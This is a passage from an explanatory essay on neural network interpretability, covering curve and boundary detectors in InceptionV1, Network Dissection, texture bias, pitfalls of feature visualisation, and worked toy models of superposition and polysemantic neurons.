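The researchers also checked the weaker responses, which strengthens the arguments from photographs and drawings. For one of the ten neurons, a researcher labelled over 800 image patches as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated or opposite curves without seeing the activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation. But strong activations are rare, and when each activation level was weighted by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, including subtle curves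 that the labeller missed. That explanation is plausible, but it does not rule out a minor second function.

Some drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move it by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill these gaps, and Gorton later found more curve detectors there by looking beyond individual neurons (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024).

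The replacement is the hardest of the seven to explain away. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that the hand-made neurons approximately matched the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-made network had around 50,000 weights, nearly four times as many as the whole digit network, but it did not handle varied colours and textures as the trained one does. The researchers had understood how the network detects the shape of a curve, but their version left out much of what makes the detection work in photographs.

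### From lines to curves, and from parts to cars

The curve neurons get most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in the layer below. In the 5 by 5 grid of weights from a small curve detector to a large one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. The large neuron becomes active when small pieces of curve appear all along that path. The weights from small curve detectors with the opposite orientation are negative at the same places.

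The negative weights make the detector specific, as they do in the hand-set edge neuron, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose the path crosses five positions, with a weight of +2 from the matching small detectors and −2 from the opposite ones. A curve that bends the right way activates only the matching detectors, to 1 at each position, so the sum is 10. A curve that bends the wrong way activates only the opposite ones, and the ReLU turns the sum of −10 into 0. A straight line might activate both kinds weakly, at 0.4 each, for a sum of 4 − 4 = 0.

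Curve detectors feed circle detectors, which are the closest match to Sanderson's loop neuron. Building them takes more stages than he described, because the network first combines edges into lines and small curves.

Olah and colleagues traced a longer circuit for dog heads across four layers. The network has one set of neurons for heads that face left and a mirrored set for heads that face right, and each set lowers the activations of the other. Later neurons take input from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The weights also depend on position, so a neuron for a head joined to a neck responds to the head only on the correct side. The researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this arrangement instead of a much simpler detector that adds up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. The layered story describes parts being assembled into wholes,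 and it has no equivalent of the step that combines the left-facing and right-facing versions of the same thing.

The car detector, a neuron in one of the middle layers, is the clearest example of parts combining into a whole. It has positive weights from wheel features at the bottom of its patch and window features at the top. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a grid of feature visualisations, one for each position in the patch, in which windows appear above wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

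The evidence that other networks do the same is weaker. Olah and colleagues showed similar curve detectors in AlexNet and two other convolutional networks, but described their evidence as anecdotal.

### Fine detail on one side and blur on the other

Curves and wheels are features that a person might have listed before looking inside a network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 that detect a feature nobody had listed. Each responds when one side of its patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. The paper gives the example of a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Photographs often have a sharp subject and an out-of-focus background, so a change in sharpness is a useful clue to where an object ends.

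The researchers found that each high-low frequency detector combines two groups of neurons in the layer below, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture, both with little regard to angle. On one side of its patch, the detector has positive weights from the fine group and negative weights from the smooth group. On the other side, the signs are reversed. The next layer uses these detectors mostly to find boundaries between objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Those eight also receive input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line endings.

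InceptionV1 has detectors that find an object's outline by combining several kinds of evidence, of which edges are only one, whereas in the layered story the outline is a chain of small edges. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, each between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers, so they are probably not an accident of one training run.

Boundary neurons also show why multiplying weights across several layers can mislead. In a simplified version, a boundary neuron adds the activations of two detectors. One detector has a weight of +1 from fine texture on the left and −1 from fine texture on the right, and the other has the reverse. Multiplying the weights through both layers gives 1 − 1 = 0 for fine texture on each side, as if texture had no effect. But when only the left side has fine texture, the first detector's activation is 1, the ReLU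 sets the second's to 0, and the boundary neuron receives 1. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary neuron.

### The connections nobody has explained

These accounts rest on the largest weights. Every neuron also has many small ones, which the researchers mostly did not examine because there are too many. Voss and colleagues write "We don't know" about how much of the explanation lies in the small weights, but they see neurons with several meanings as a reason to think it could be a lot. This is less of a concern for the curve circuit than for the others, because the hand-made version worked on drawn curves without the small weights.

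*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, reports how well a circuit could stand in for a category's output unit after the researchers removed connections. A median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. But the score at first rose as they removed connections, to a median peak of 188 per cent of the full network's score. A faithful copy of a unit should not score nearly twice as high as the unit itself, so the removed connections must have affected the score, and the 5 per cent result does not show that small weights can be ignored. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways.

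Other neurons fit no single description. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Many in the fifth layer seem to be early detectors of some animal's body part but still respond to much else. Even a neuron with a single meaning can be hard to name. One in the sixth layer seemed to detect upward curves, with odd extra responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The researchers took it as an example of how subjective naming neurons can be.

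### Are single neurons special?

The Circuits articles and the layered story both focus mainly on individual neurons. A layer's neurons can also be combined into infinitely many directions, and earlier work had found random combinations to be as interpretable as single neurons. If that were true, a neuron with a clear meaning would be no more significant than any other direction.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the claim. They collected images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared these with the places people had marked for each concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the area covered by either region. A neuron counts as a detector of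 its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

They then rotated the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 mixtures that carry the same information. Suppose there were only two neurons, A, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cars, and B, which is the reverse. A rotation by 45 degrees gives C = 0.71A + 0.71B and D = 0.71A − 0.71B. C is 0.71 for both dogs and cars, while D is 0.71 for dogs and −0.71 for cars. A later layer could recover A by computing 0.71C + 0.71D, so it could classify images just as well, but neither C nor D responds only to dogs, as A does.

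A random rotation reduced the number of distinct detectors in the layer by 80 per cent. The number fell gradually as the rotation increased. The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the rotation on AlexNets trained on two other sets of photographs and again found a significant drop.

This is good evidence that training lines up some meanings with single neurons, as the layered story assumes. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the network treats neurons differently from mixtures of them. But the test compares neurons only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might be clearer still.

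The test for counting a neuron as a detector is also lenient. If a neuron's active region and a concept's region each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron passes. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold did not affect the networks' ranking. They also had people judge the labels in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. Among neurons that people found interpretable, raters accepted the method's label for 71 per cent in the last convolutional layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted labels written by people for 91 and 82 per cent, respectively.

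The method found broadly the order that the story predicts. Colours and textures dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and most object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. But the list of concepts did not include curves or boundaries, so the method could not have found the intermediate steps. The Circuits group noticed that the method matched some curve and boundary neurons in InceptionV1 to objects that were unlikely to be detected in such an early layer, and that it labelled a detector of left-pointing whiskers as a cat.

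### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A network can contain shape detectors and still rely on other features to classify an image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compare two explanations of how convolutional networks (CNNs) recognize objects. The shape hypothesis, which they trace to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review among others, is that networks combine edges into parts and parts into objects. The texture hypothesis is that networks rely more on surface patterns, such as fur, than on overall shape.

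They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, for example a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The table shows how often the people and each network chose the shape or the texture, counting only answers that matched one or the other.

| Classifier | Chose the shape (per cent) | Chose the texture (per cent) |
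|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The restriction to matching answers matters because many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The use of artificial images may also have affected the networks' answers, although the researchers chose this design partly because silhouettes and line drawings are even less like photographs. The gap between people and networks is too large for either problem to explain fully.

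Geirhos's team also tested networks that use only small patches of the image and cannot relate distant ones, and the results show why a network might rely on texture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the layout of most objects, such a network included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. Much of the task can therefore be done without assembling parts. As with the digit network, training reduced the loss in the ways that the images made easy.

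The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained ResNet-50 again. It now chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The same small-patch network reached only 10 per cent accuracy on the repainted images. So a convolutional network can learn to depend on overall shape when its training images require it.

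Olah and colleagues answered this criticism in *Zoom In*. They thought that many of the sceptical papers made more careful claims than the popular belief that networks detect only texture. They also noted that researchers lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The circuits give some grounds for making this distinction, since a detector of car-like surfaces would not need windows to be above wheels, and a fur detector would not need separate left and right versions of a head.

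That reply supports the claim that shape detectors exist, which the conflict images don't test. It gives less support to the layered story as an account of how the network classifies images. GoogLeNet contains the curve, dog and car neurons, yet it classified the conflict images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. The two findings can both be true if the final layers combine evidence from many neurons and the texture evidence usually outweighs the shape evidence.

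### A feather detector that displays a doughnut

Feature visualisation provides the first of the seven arguments for curve detectors, and the Circuits researchers also use its pictures to label neurons in their diagrams of weights. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) whether such pictures can misrepresent how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

They first built a deliberate fake into InceptionV1. The original network has an output unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualisation. A new unit A combines them, with k as a large constant:

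A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 7 and D = 2. E is 1, so the first term is ReLU(−98) = 0, the second is 7, and A is 7. During visualisation E is 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows a doughnut. Shuffling the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

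Nobody expects gradient descent to build such a trap by itself, so the fake shows only that the method can fail. The researchers' test on an ordinary network matters more. If a visualisation of a cat unit captures what the unit responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. They found that visualisations and natural images took largely different paths through the network. They also proved that visualisation gives guaranteed answers only for a very small set of functions, unless much is already known about the network.

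The Circuits group had partly conceded the point. In 2017 Olah and two co-authors wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and *Zoom In* pairs visualisations with photographs, which would reveal whether a supposed doughnut detector also responds to feathers. The criticism does little to weaken the case for curve detectors, which also rests on their responses to drawn curves and photographs and on the hand-made replacement. The evidence is weaker for neurons that the researchers named after a quick look at a visualisation and a few photographs, and the small pictures of windows and wheels in the car diagram are themselves visualisations.

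### Can people predict what a neuron responds to?

Another check is to ask people who have no stake in the answer. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people online to judge 767 units from nine networks, and collected over 130,000 answers. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

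With natural photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60 per cent of trials, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They did worse with feature visualisations as references for every network, even one trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, which researchers had hoped would give clearer visualisations.

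The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from about a million images to 400 million. None of the nine was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The larger ones might have been if their extra size had let them give each feature its own neuron. The two newest designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, scored slightly lower, though most differences between the networks were not statistically significant.

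The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole collection. When the researchers chose photographs with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply. People can often recognise the best example of what a neuron responds to without knowing what the neuron does on an ordinary photograph. The low scores for single units don't contradict the Circuits researchers, who had allowed that some features are directions over several neurons. The scores do count against the story's simpler assumption that each neuron has one recognisable function.

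### Transformers and language models

Many newer vision models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each as a list of numbers, and can combine information from any of the patches in every layer. Even the first layer can therefore relate opposite corners of the image. If simple features still come first in these models, the small image regions covered by units in early convolutional layers can't be the only reason.

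Simple features do come first. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) assigned concepts to neurons in several vision transformers and found mostly colours in the early layers, many textures and materials in the middle ones, and objects and natural things such as animals in the late ones. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons had the label "green", while most concepts in later layers appeared only once or twice. DINOv2, which learns without labels, departed somewhat from the pattern, as its number of concepts fell slightly across the early layers and rose sharply in the last. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) reports a similar order. Its early features include one for repetitive patterns that resemble dishcloths and one for the last patch in each row, which reflects position rather than image content. Middle features respond to mesh or to folded fabric such as theatre curtains, and later ones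 to dog ears, fingers holding something and odometers.

The features progress from simple to complex, but the steps are colours, textures and objects, rather than the edges, parts and objects of the story. The labels also show only the order in which features appear. Showing that a network builds a dog's head out of ears and a snout requires tracing the weights or changing the activations, as the Circuits work did for a few neurons of InceptionV1.

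A progression from surface form to meaning can describe only half of what a language model does, because a model that predicts the next word has to turn its representations back into words at the end. The first half has some support. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained small classifiers to read grammatical information from the layers of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. On average, parts of speech appeared in the earliest layers, followed by sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing. In individual sentences, though, the model sometimes revised its early reading of a word in later layers. Finding a property in a layer with a classifier also doesn't show that the model uses it there.

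## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This doesn't fit the layered story, in which each edge, loop and digit has its own neuron. But sharing neurons among unrelated things can be a sensible way to use a layer, and designers sometimes do it deliberately. The choice of output layer for the digit network shows the benefits and drawbacks of sharing.

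### Ten output neurons or four

The digit network's ten output neurons are a local code, with one neuron for each digit. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen asks whether ten is wasteful. Four on/off neurons can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, more than enough for ten digits, so a network could give its answer in binary, with 0111 for a 7 and 1001 for a 9.

| Output neuron | Digits that should activate it |
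|---|---|
| Eights | 8, 9 |
| Fours | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Twos | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Ones | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |

Nielsen reports that a network with ten outputs learns to recognise digits better than one with four, and he considers this comparison the real justification for using ten. He tentatively suggests that ten works better because the parts of a 0 are good evidence for a 0, whereas no simple shape separates 8 and 9 from all the other digits. He leaves open whether a cleverer learning algorithm could make four outputs work.

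The four-neuron code is a distributed representation, because each digit is a pattern over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several digits. The ones neuron is polysemantic by design, since it activates for 1s, 3s, 5s, 7s and 9s, which have no shape in common. The code still loses no information, and it is easy to compute from the ten-neuron version. A neuron with weights of +10 from the five odd outputs and a bias of −5 would work as the ones neuron. Computing the code directly from strokes and blobs is difficult.

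A code can also be local for some things and distributed for others. In the layered story, the second hidden layer has a local code for loops and lines but a distributed code for digits, since it represents a 9 as an upper loop together with a long line. The upper-loop neuron responds to both 8s and 9s, but it isn't considered polysemantic because both digits have an upper loop. The puzzling neurons respond to inputs with no shared feature that anyone can find.

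### Coarse coding

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the classic case for sharing computing elements among entities. They describe the local scheme, with one computing element for each entity, as the most straightforward. It is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge in it, and they thought this naturalness had led many people to assume it was also the best scheme.

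One of their main arguments is that neurons with broad, overlapping responses, which they call coarse coding, can locate something more precisely than the same number of narrow ones. For example, a layer might have to record which cell of a 12 by 12 grid contains a bright dot. A local code, with one neuron per cell, needs 144 neurons. A coarse code can instead cover the grid with 3 by 3 tiles, each with a neuron that is active when the dot is anywhere inside it. A second set of tiles is shifted one cell right and one cell down, and a third set is shifted two cells each way. Counting the tiles that stick out over the edges, the three sets have 16, 25 and 25 tiles, or 66 in all. A dot activates one neuron from each set, and only one cell lies inside all three of those tiles. The 66 neurons therefore locate the dot exactly, although most of them respond to nine cells.

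Hinton and his co-authors give a general rule that accuracy grows in proportion to n × rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of neurons, r is the radius of their fields, and k is the number of dimensions in the space. On a flat grid k is 2, so fields three times as wide give the same accuracy with a third as many neurons, apart from the extra tiles at the edges. Along a line k is 1, so wider fields don't improve accuracy.

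The method fails when there are too many dots. If the top left cell is (1, 1), dots at (1, 1) and (3, 3) together activate five neurons. Adding a third dot at (2, 2) activates no others, so the code can't distinguish these two dots from all three. Coarse coding works only if few things are present at once. In later work on superposition, the same condition determines whether networks can usefully share neurons.

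In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton lists other strengths of using one neuron per thing, including that such codes are easy to set up by hand, as Sanderson's edge neuron was. But they handle data made of parts poorly. Hinton asks whether a network has a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen, and if so, whether it set that neuron aside in advance or created it on the spot. A network with separate neurons for size, colour and make avoids this problem.

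### Are random directions as meaningful as neurons?

These arguments concerned how a designer might build a network, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied trained networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Using networks trained on MNIST digits or on photographs, they collected the images that most activated a given neuron and looked for something the images had in common. Then they did the same for random directions, which mix all the neurons of a layer with random weights. The images for a random direction seemed to share as much as the images for a neuron, so the researchers suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

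*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* disputes what it calls the default assumption, that random mixtures of neurons are as interpretable as single neurons. Its rotation test found far fewer concept detectors among random mixtures than among neurons. The test relied on image regions that people had marked beforehand, whereas Szegedy's group judged a handful of top images by eye.

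Judging a neuron's top images by eye is a weak test of whether it detects a meaningful feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues that found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. One likely reason is that activations form clusters. If the activations for the ten digits form ten separate clusters, the images farthest along any direction will come mostly from whichever cluster lies farthest that way, so most of them will show the same digit. They would look meaningful even if no later layer used that direction.

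The 2013 observation was probably sound. It shows that nine similar pictures are poor evidence that a neuron has one meaning, a criticism that applies equally to many published claims about single neurons. But it doesn't show that neurons are no better than random directions.

### Cat faces and the fronts of cars

Researchers had seen neurons with mixed responses before the Circuits articles. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) searched for inputs that strongly activate neurons in an image classifier's hidden fully connected layers, the part most like the digit network. For one neuron, the search kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever it started. For others, it produced something more uniform, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. The paper concludes that researchers knew very little about what these neurons do.

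The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is usually called 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer 4e. Olah and colleagues argue that it responds to separate things rather than to a feature cats and cars share, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side. Feature visualisation of the neuron produces the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Visualisations can mislead, as the false doughnut detector showed, but the photographs that activate the neuron also include all three.

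Calling two things "unrelated" involves human judgement. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) describe a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" that neuroscientists found in a human patient, which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons represent several concepts at once. But the neuron could equally represent one concept, since both women starred in the sitcom *Friends*.

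Barez and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly, and if changing its activation in each case alters the behaviour associated with that concept. A neuron that is active for car fronts but has no effect on how the network treats cars would not qualify.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. Suppose a neuron that responds only to wheels has a weight of +0.8 to a neuron that responds only to cars. That weight means that wheels count as evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five meanings, Olah and colleagues point out, the one weight is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings. If the first neuron also responds to cat legs, the same +0.8 makes cat legs count as evidence for whatever else the second neuron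 responds to. The network may cancel these unwanted effects with negative weights from other neurons, so a researcher has to examine much of the layer to interpret one weight.

Olah and colleagues proposed that the cause is superposition, in which a circuit spreads a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of them. In their main example, InceptionV1 detects cars with one dedicated neuron, then spreads the car feature over several dog neurons. This example shows that the network spreads features this way, but it doesn't show why.

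### Two features in one neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the explanation on networks small enough to understand completely. In a trained network nobody knows in advance what the features are. In the toy model, the researchers choose them. The input x is simply a list of feature values, and each feature is 0 most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A feature that is rarely active is called sparse. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden neurons and then tries to rebuild it:

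h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction in the hidden layer. The transposed matrix Wᵀ recovers each feature by multiplying the hidden activations by that feature's direction and adding up the products. The model then adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, which helps remove errors from the result. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, and errors count more for features that the researchers made more important.

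The smallest case has two features and one hidden neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* compares three natural choices for the weights W. The weights [1, 0] keep the first feature and discard the second, and [0, 1] do the opposite. The weights [1, −1] store both by giving them opposite signs on the same neuron. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

- If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0, which is correct.
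- If only feature 2 is active, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1, which is also correct.
- If both are active, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, so the network loses both.

Shi and colleagues work out when sharing is better than discarding a feature, for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. Discarding one feature gives an average squared error of p. Sharing gives an error of 2 only when both features are active, which averages 2p², so sharing is better if p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with discarding. They point out that guessing a discarded feature's average value would be better than always guessing 0. That lowers the error from discarding to p(1 − p), so sharing is then better only if p is below one third.

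The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the best estimate of feature 1 from h is its average plus half of h. When only feature 2 is active, this estimate falls below feature 1's average, although the correct value is 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear readout can account for more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more generally that it would be hard to see how purely linear networks could use overlapping directions without harming their performance, and says that nonlinearities solve the problem.

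The calculation also explains why the change is sudden. As features become rarer, the losses of the two solutions change smoothly, but at the point where they cross, the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water. They checked the calculated boundaries by training ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance. Training doesn't always end in one of these two solutions. Shi and colleagues mention a later calculation by Tom McGrath, which found that when both features matter and are often active, the two weights can settle near 0.71 each, so the neuron responds to both features in the same way.

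### Five features in two neurons

With more neurons, features can overlap at angles instead of pointing in exactly opposite directions. One of Elhage and colleagues' example networks has five features of decreasing importance and two hidden neurons. When every feature is always active, the network gives each of the two most important features its own direction and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, as two opposite pairs. When each is absent 90 per cent of the time, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

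Suppose the pentagon's five directions each have squared length 1.447, with 72 degrees between neighbours, and every bias is −0.447. When one feature is active with value 1, the sums are 1.447 for that feature, 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 for each neighbour, and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 for each of the other two. Adding the bias lowers these to 1, 0 and −1.618, and the ReLU changes the negative values to 0. The network therefore rebuilds this input exactly, even though it represents five features with two neurons.

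It goes wrong when several features are active at once. The next table numbers the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon.

| Active features (each with value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, neighbours | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, 144 degrees apart | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

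When two neighbouring features are active, both are correctly identified but come out too large. When two features 144 degrees apart are active, both disappear, and the inactive feature between them comes out at 0.447. This is the same failure as with the crowded dots, plus a false detection. When all five are active, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is in the same state as when none is active, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same limit with colours. If red, green and blue are three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, a dark red and a medium salmon pink land on the same point. If a colour may contain at most two of the three, each point stands for only one colour.

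Whether the pentagon is worth these errors depends on how often features are active together. For on-off features of equal importance, we can calculate each arrangement's average squared error over every combination of active features. Each feature that an arrangement drops adds p(1 − p) to this error, where p is the probability that the feature is on.

| Chance that each feature is active | Two features, one direction each | Four features, two opposite pairs | Five features, pentagon |
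|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in Elhage and colleagues' trained networks, from separate directions to pairs to the pentagon, and the pairs and the pentagon are best at the same two levels of sparsity. The features in those networks took values between 0 and 1 and differed in importance, so the match is closer than one would expect. The point at which sharing begins to help also varies with the model. In a related model with a quadratic output, which Shi and colleagues describe, features share directions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. An on-off feature has a kurtosis above 3 if it is active less than about 21 per cent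 of the time.

The pentagon makes both neurons polysemantic. The first feature's direction lies along neuron A, and the table shows each neuron's activation when a single feature is active.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

Neuron A responds to all five features and neuron B to four. The outputs depend only on the angles between the directions, so rotating the whole pentagon would change these numbers but not what the network does. No rotation would give a neuron a single meaning, because each neuron always responds to at least four of the five features. A neuron has no response to a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis, and this can be true of at most one feature because no two corners of a regular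 pentagon lie opposite each other.

The same arithmetic explains why weights between features can mislead. In the pentagon, the effective weight from feature 1 to its neighbour's output is 0.447, although the two features are unrelated in the data. The bias cancels this exactly, but a researcher who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that feature 1 is evidence for feature 2. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining one answer of a network to explaining how it works in general.

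Elhage and colleagues measured how much space each feature gets, in units of one neuron. They divided the fourth power of the length of the feature's direction by the sum of that direction's squared dot products with every feature's direction, including its own. For the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5, so the five features together use up the two neurons. Features in an opposite pair get 1/2 each, those in a triangle 2/3, and those at the corners of a tetrahedron 3/4. Features in trained toy models cluster at these fractions. According to Shi and colleagues, Elhage's group considered its detailed catalogue of shapes tentative, and other training objectives produce different arrangements.

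### What the toy model leaves out

The pentagon rebuilds a feature exactly only at full strength, because the negative bias that removes false detections also shrinks true ones. A feature with value 0.5 gives a sum of 0.724, which the bias reduces to 0.276, and any value below about 0.31 comes out as 0. So doubling an activation doesn't simply double what a later layer receives. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats such effects as a difficulty for the idea that directions alone are the basic units of a network.

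Two neurons are also a very small space, with large overlaps. In a wide layer the directions can be much closer to perpendicular. For n directions of length 1 in d neurons, the largest overlap between any two cannot be less than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the formula gives a lower limit of about 0.095, compared with overlaps of 0.31 and 0.81 in the pentagon. Actual overlaps can be larger, and even small ones add up when many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active before a readout of this kind starts to misidentify them. For features active at random, that number grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. For a guarantee that covers every possible combination, it grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, but only a small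 share of them can be active together.

The toy model also only stores features and reads them back, while a layer in a real network has to compute something new from them, so training may behave differently. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a layer of 50 neurons had to compute a function of each feature. When training minimised squared errors, it produced a naive solution in which features did not share neurons. When training minimised the fourth power of the errors, features did share neurons, with 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. The fourth power favours many small errors over one large one. Ten errors of 0.3 add up to 0.9 when squared, almost as much as a single error of 1, but to only 0.08 when raised to the fourth power. Whether features share neurons therefore depends on what training penalises, as well as on how many features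 there are.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network that stores more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features. But a neuron can also be polysemantic in a layer that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The simplest case is a rotation, like the 45-degree turn that left a dog neuron and a car neuron each responding to both animals and vehicles. Shi and colleagues point out that the two features' directions are still perpendicular after such a turn. The features therefore don't overlap, and the polysemanticity comes from the choice of axes. A ReLU discourages such turns, and Barez and colleagues say that a layer with this kind of function has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are significant in a way other directions aren't. Transformer layers pass information along a shared list of numbers called the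 residual stream. No such function is applied to this list, so nothing pushes features to line up with individual numbers. Anyone who tries to interpret those numbers one at a time should expect each to mix unrelated features, whether or not the stream holds more features than dimensions.

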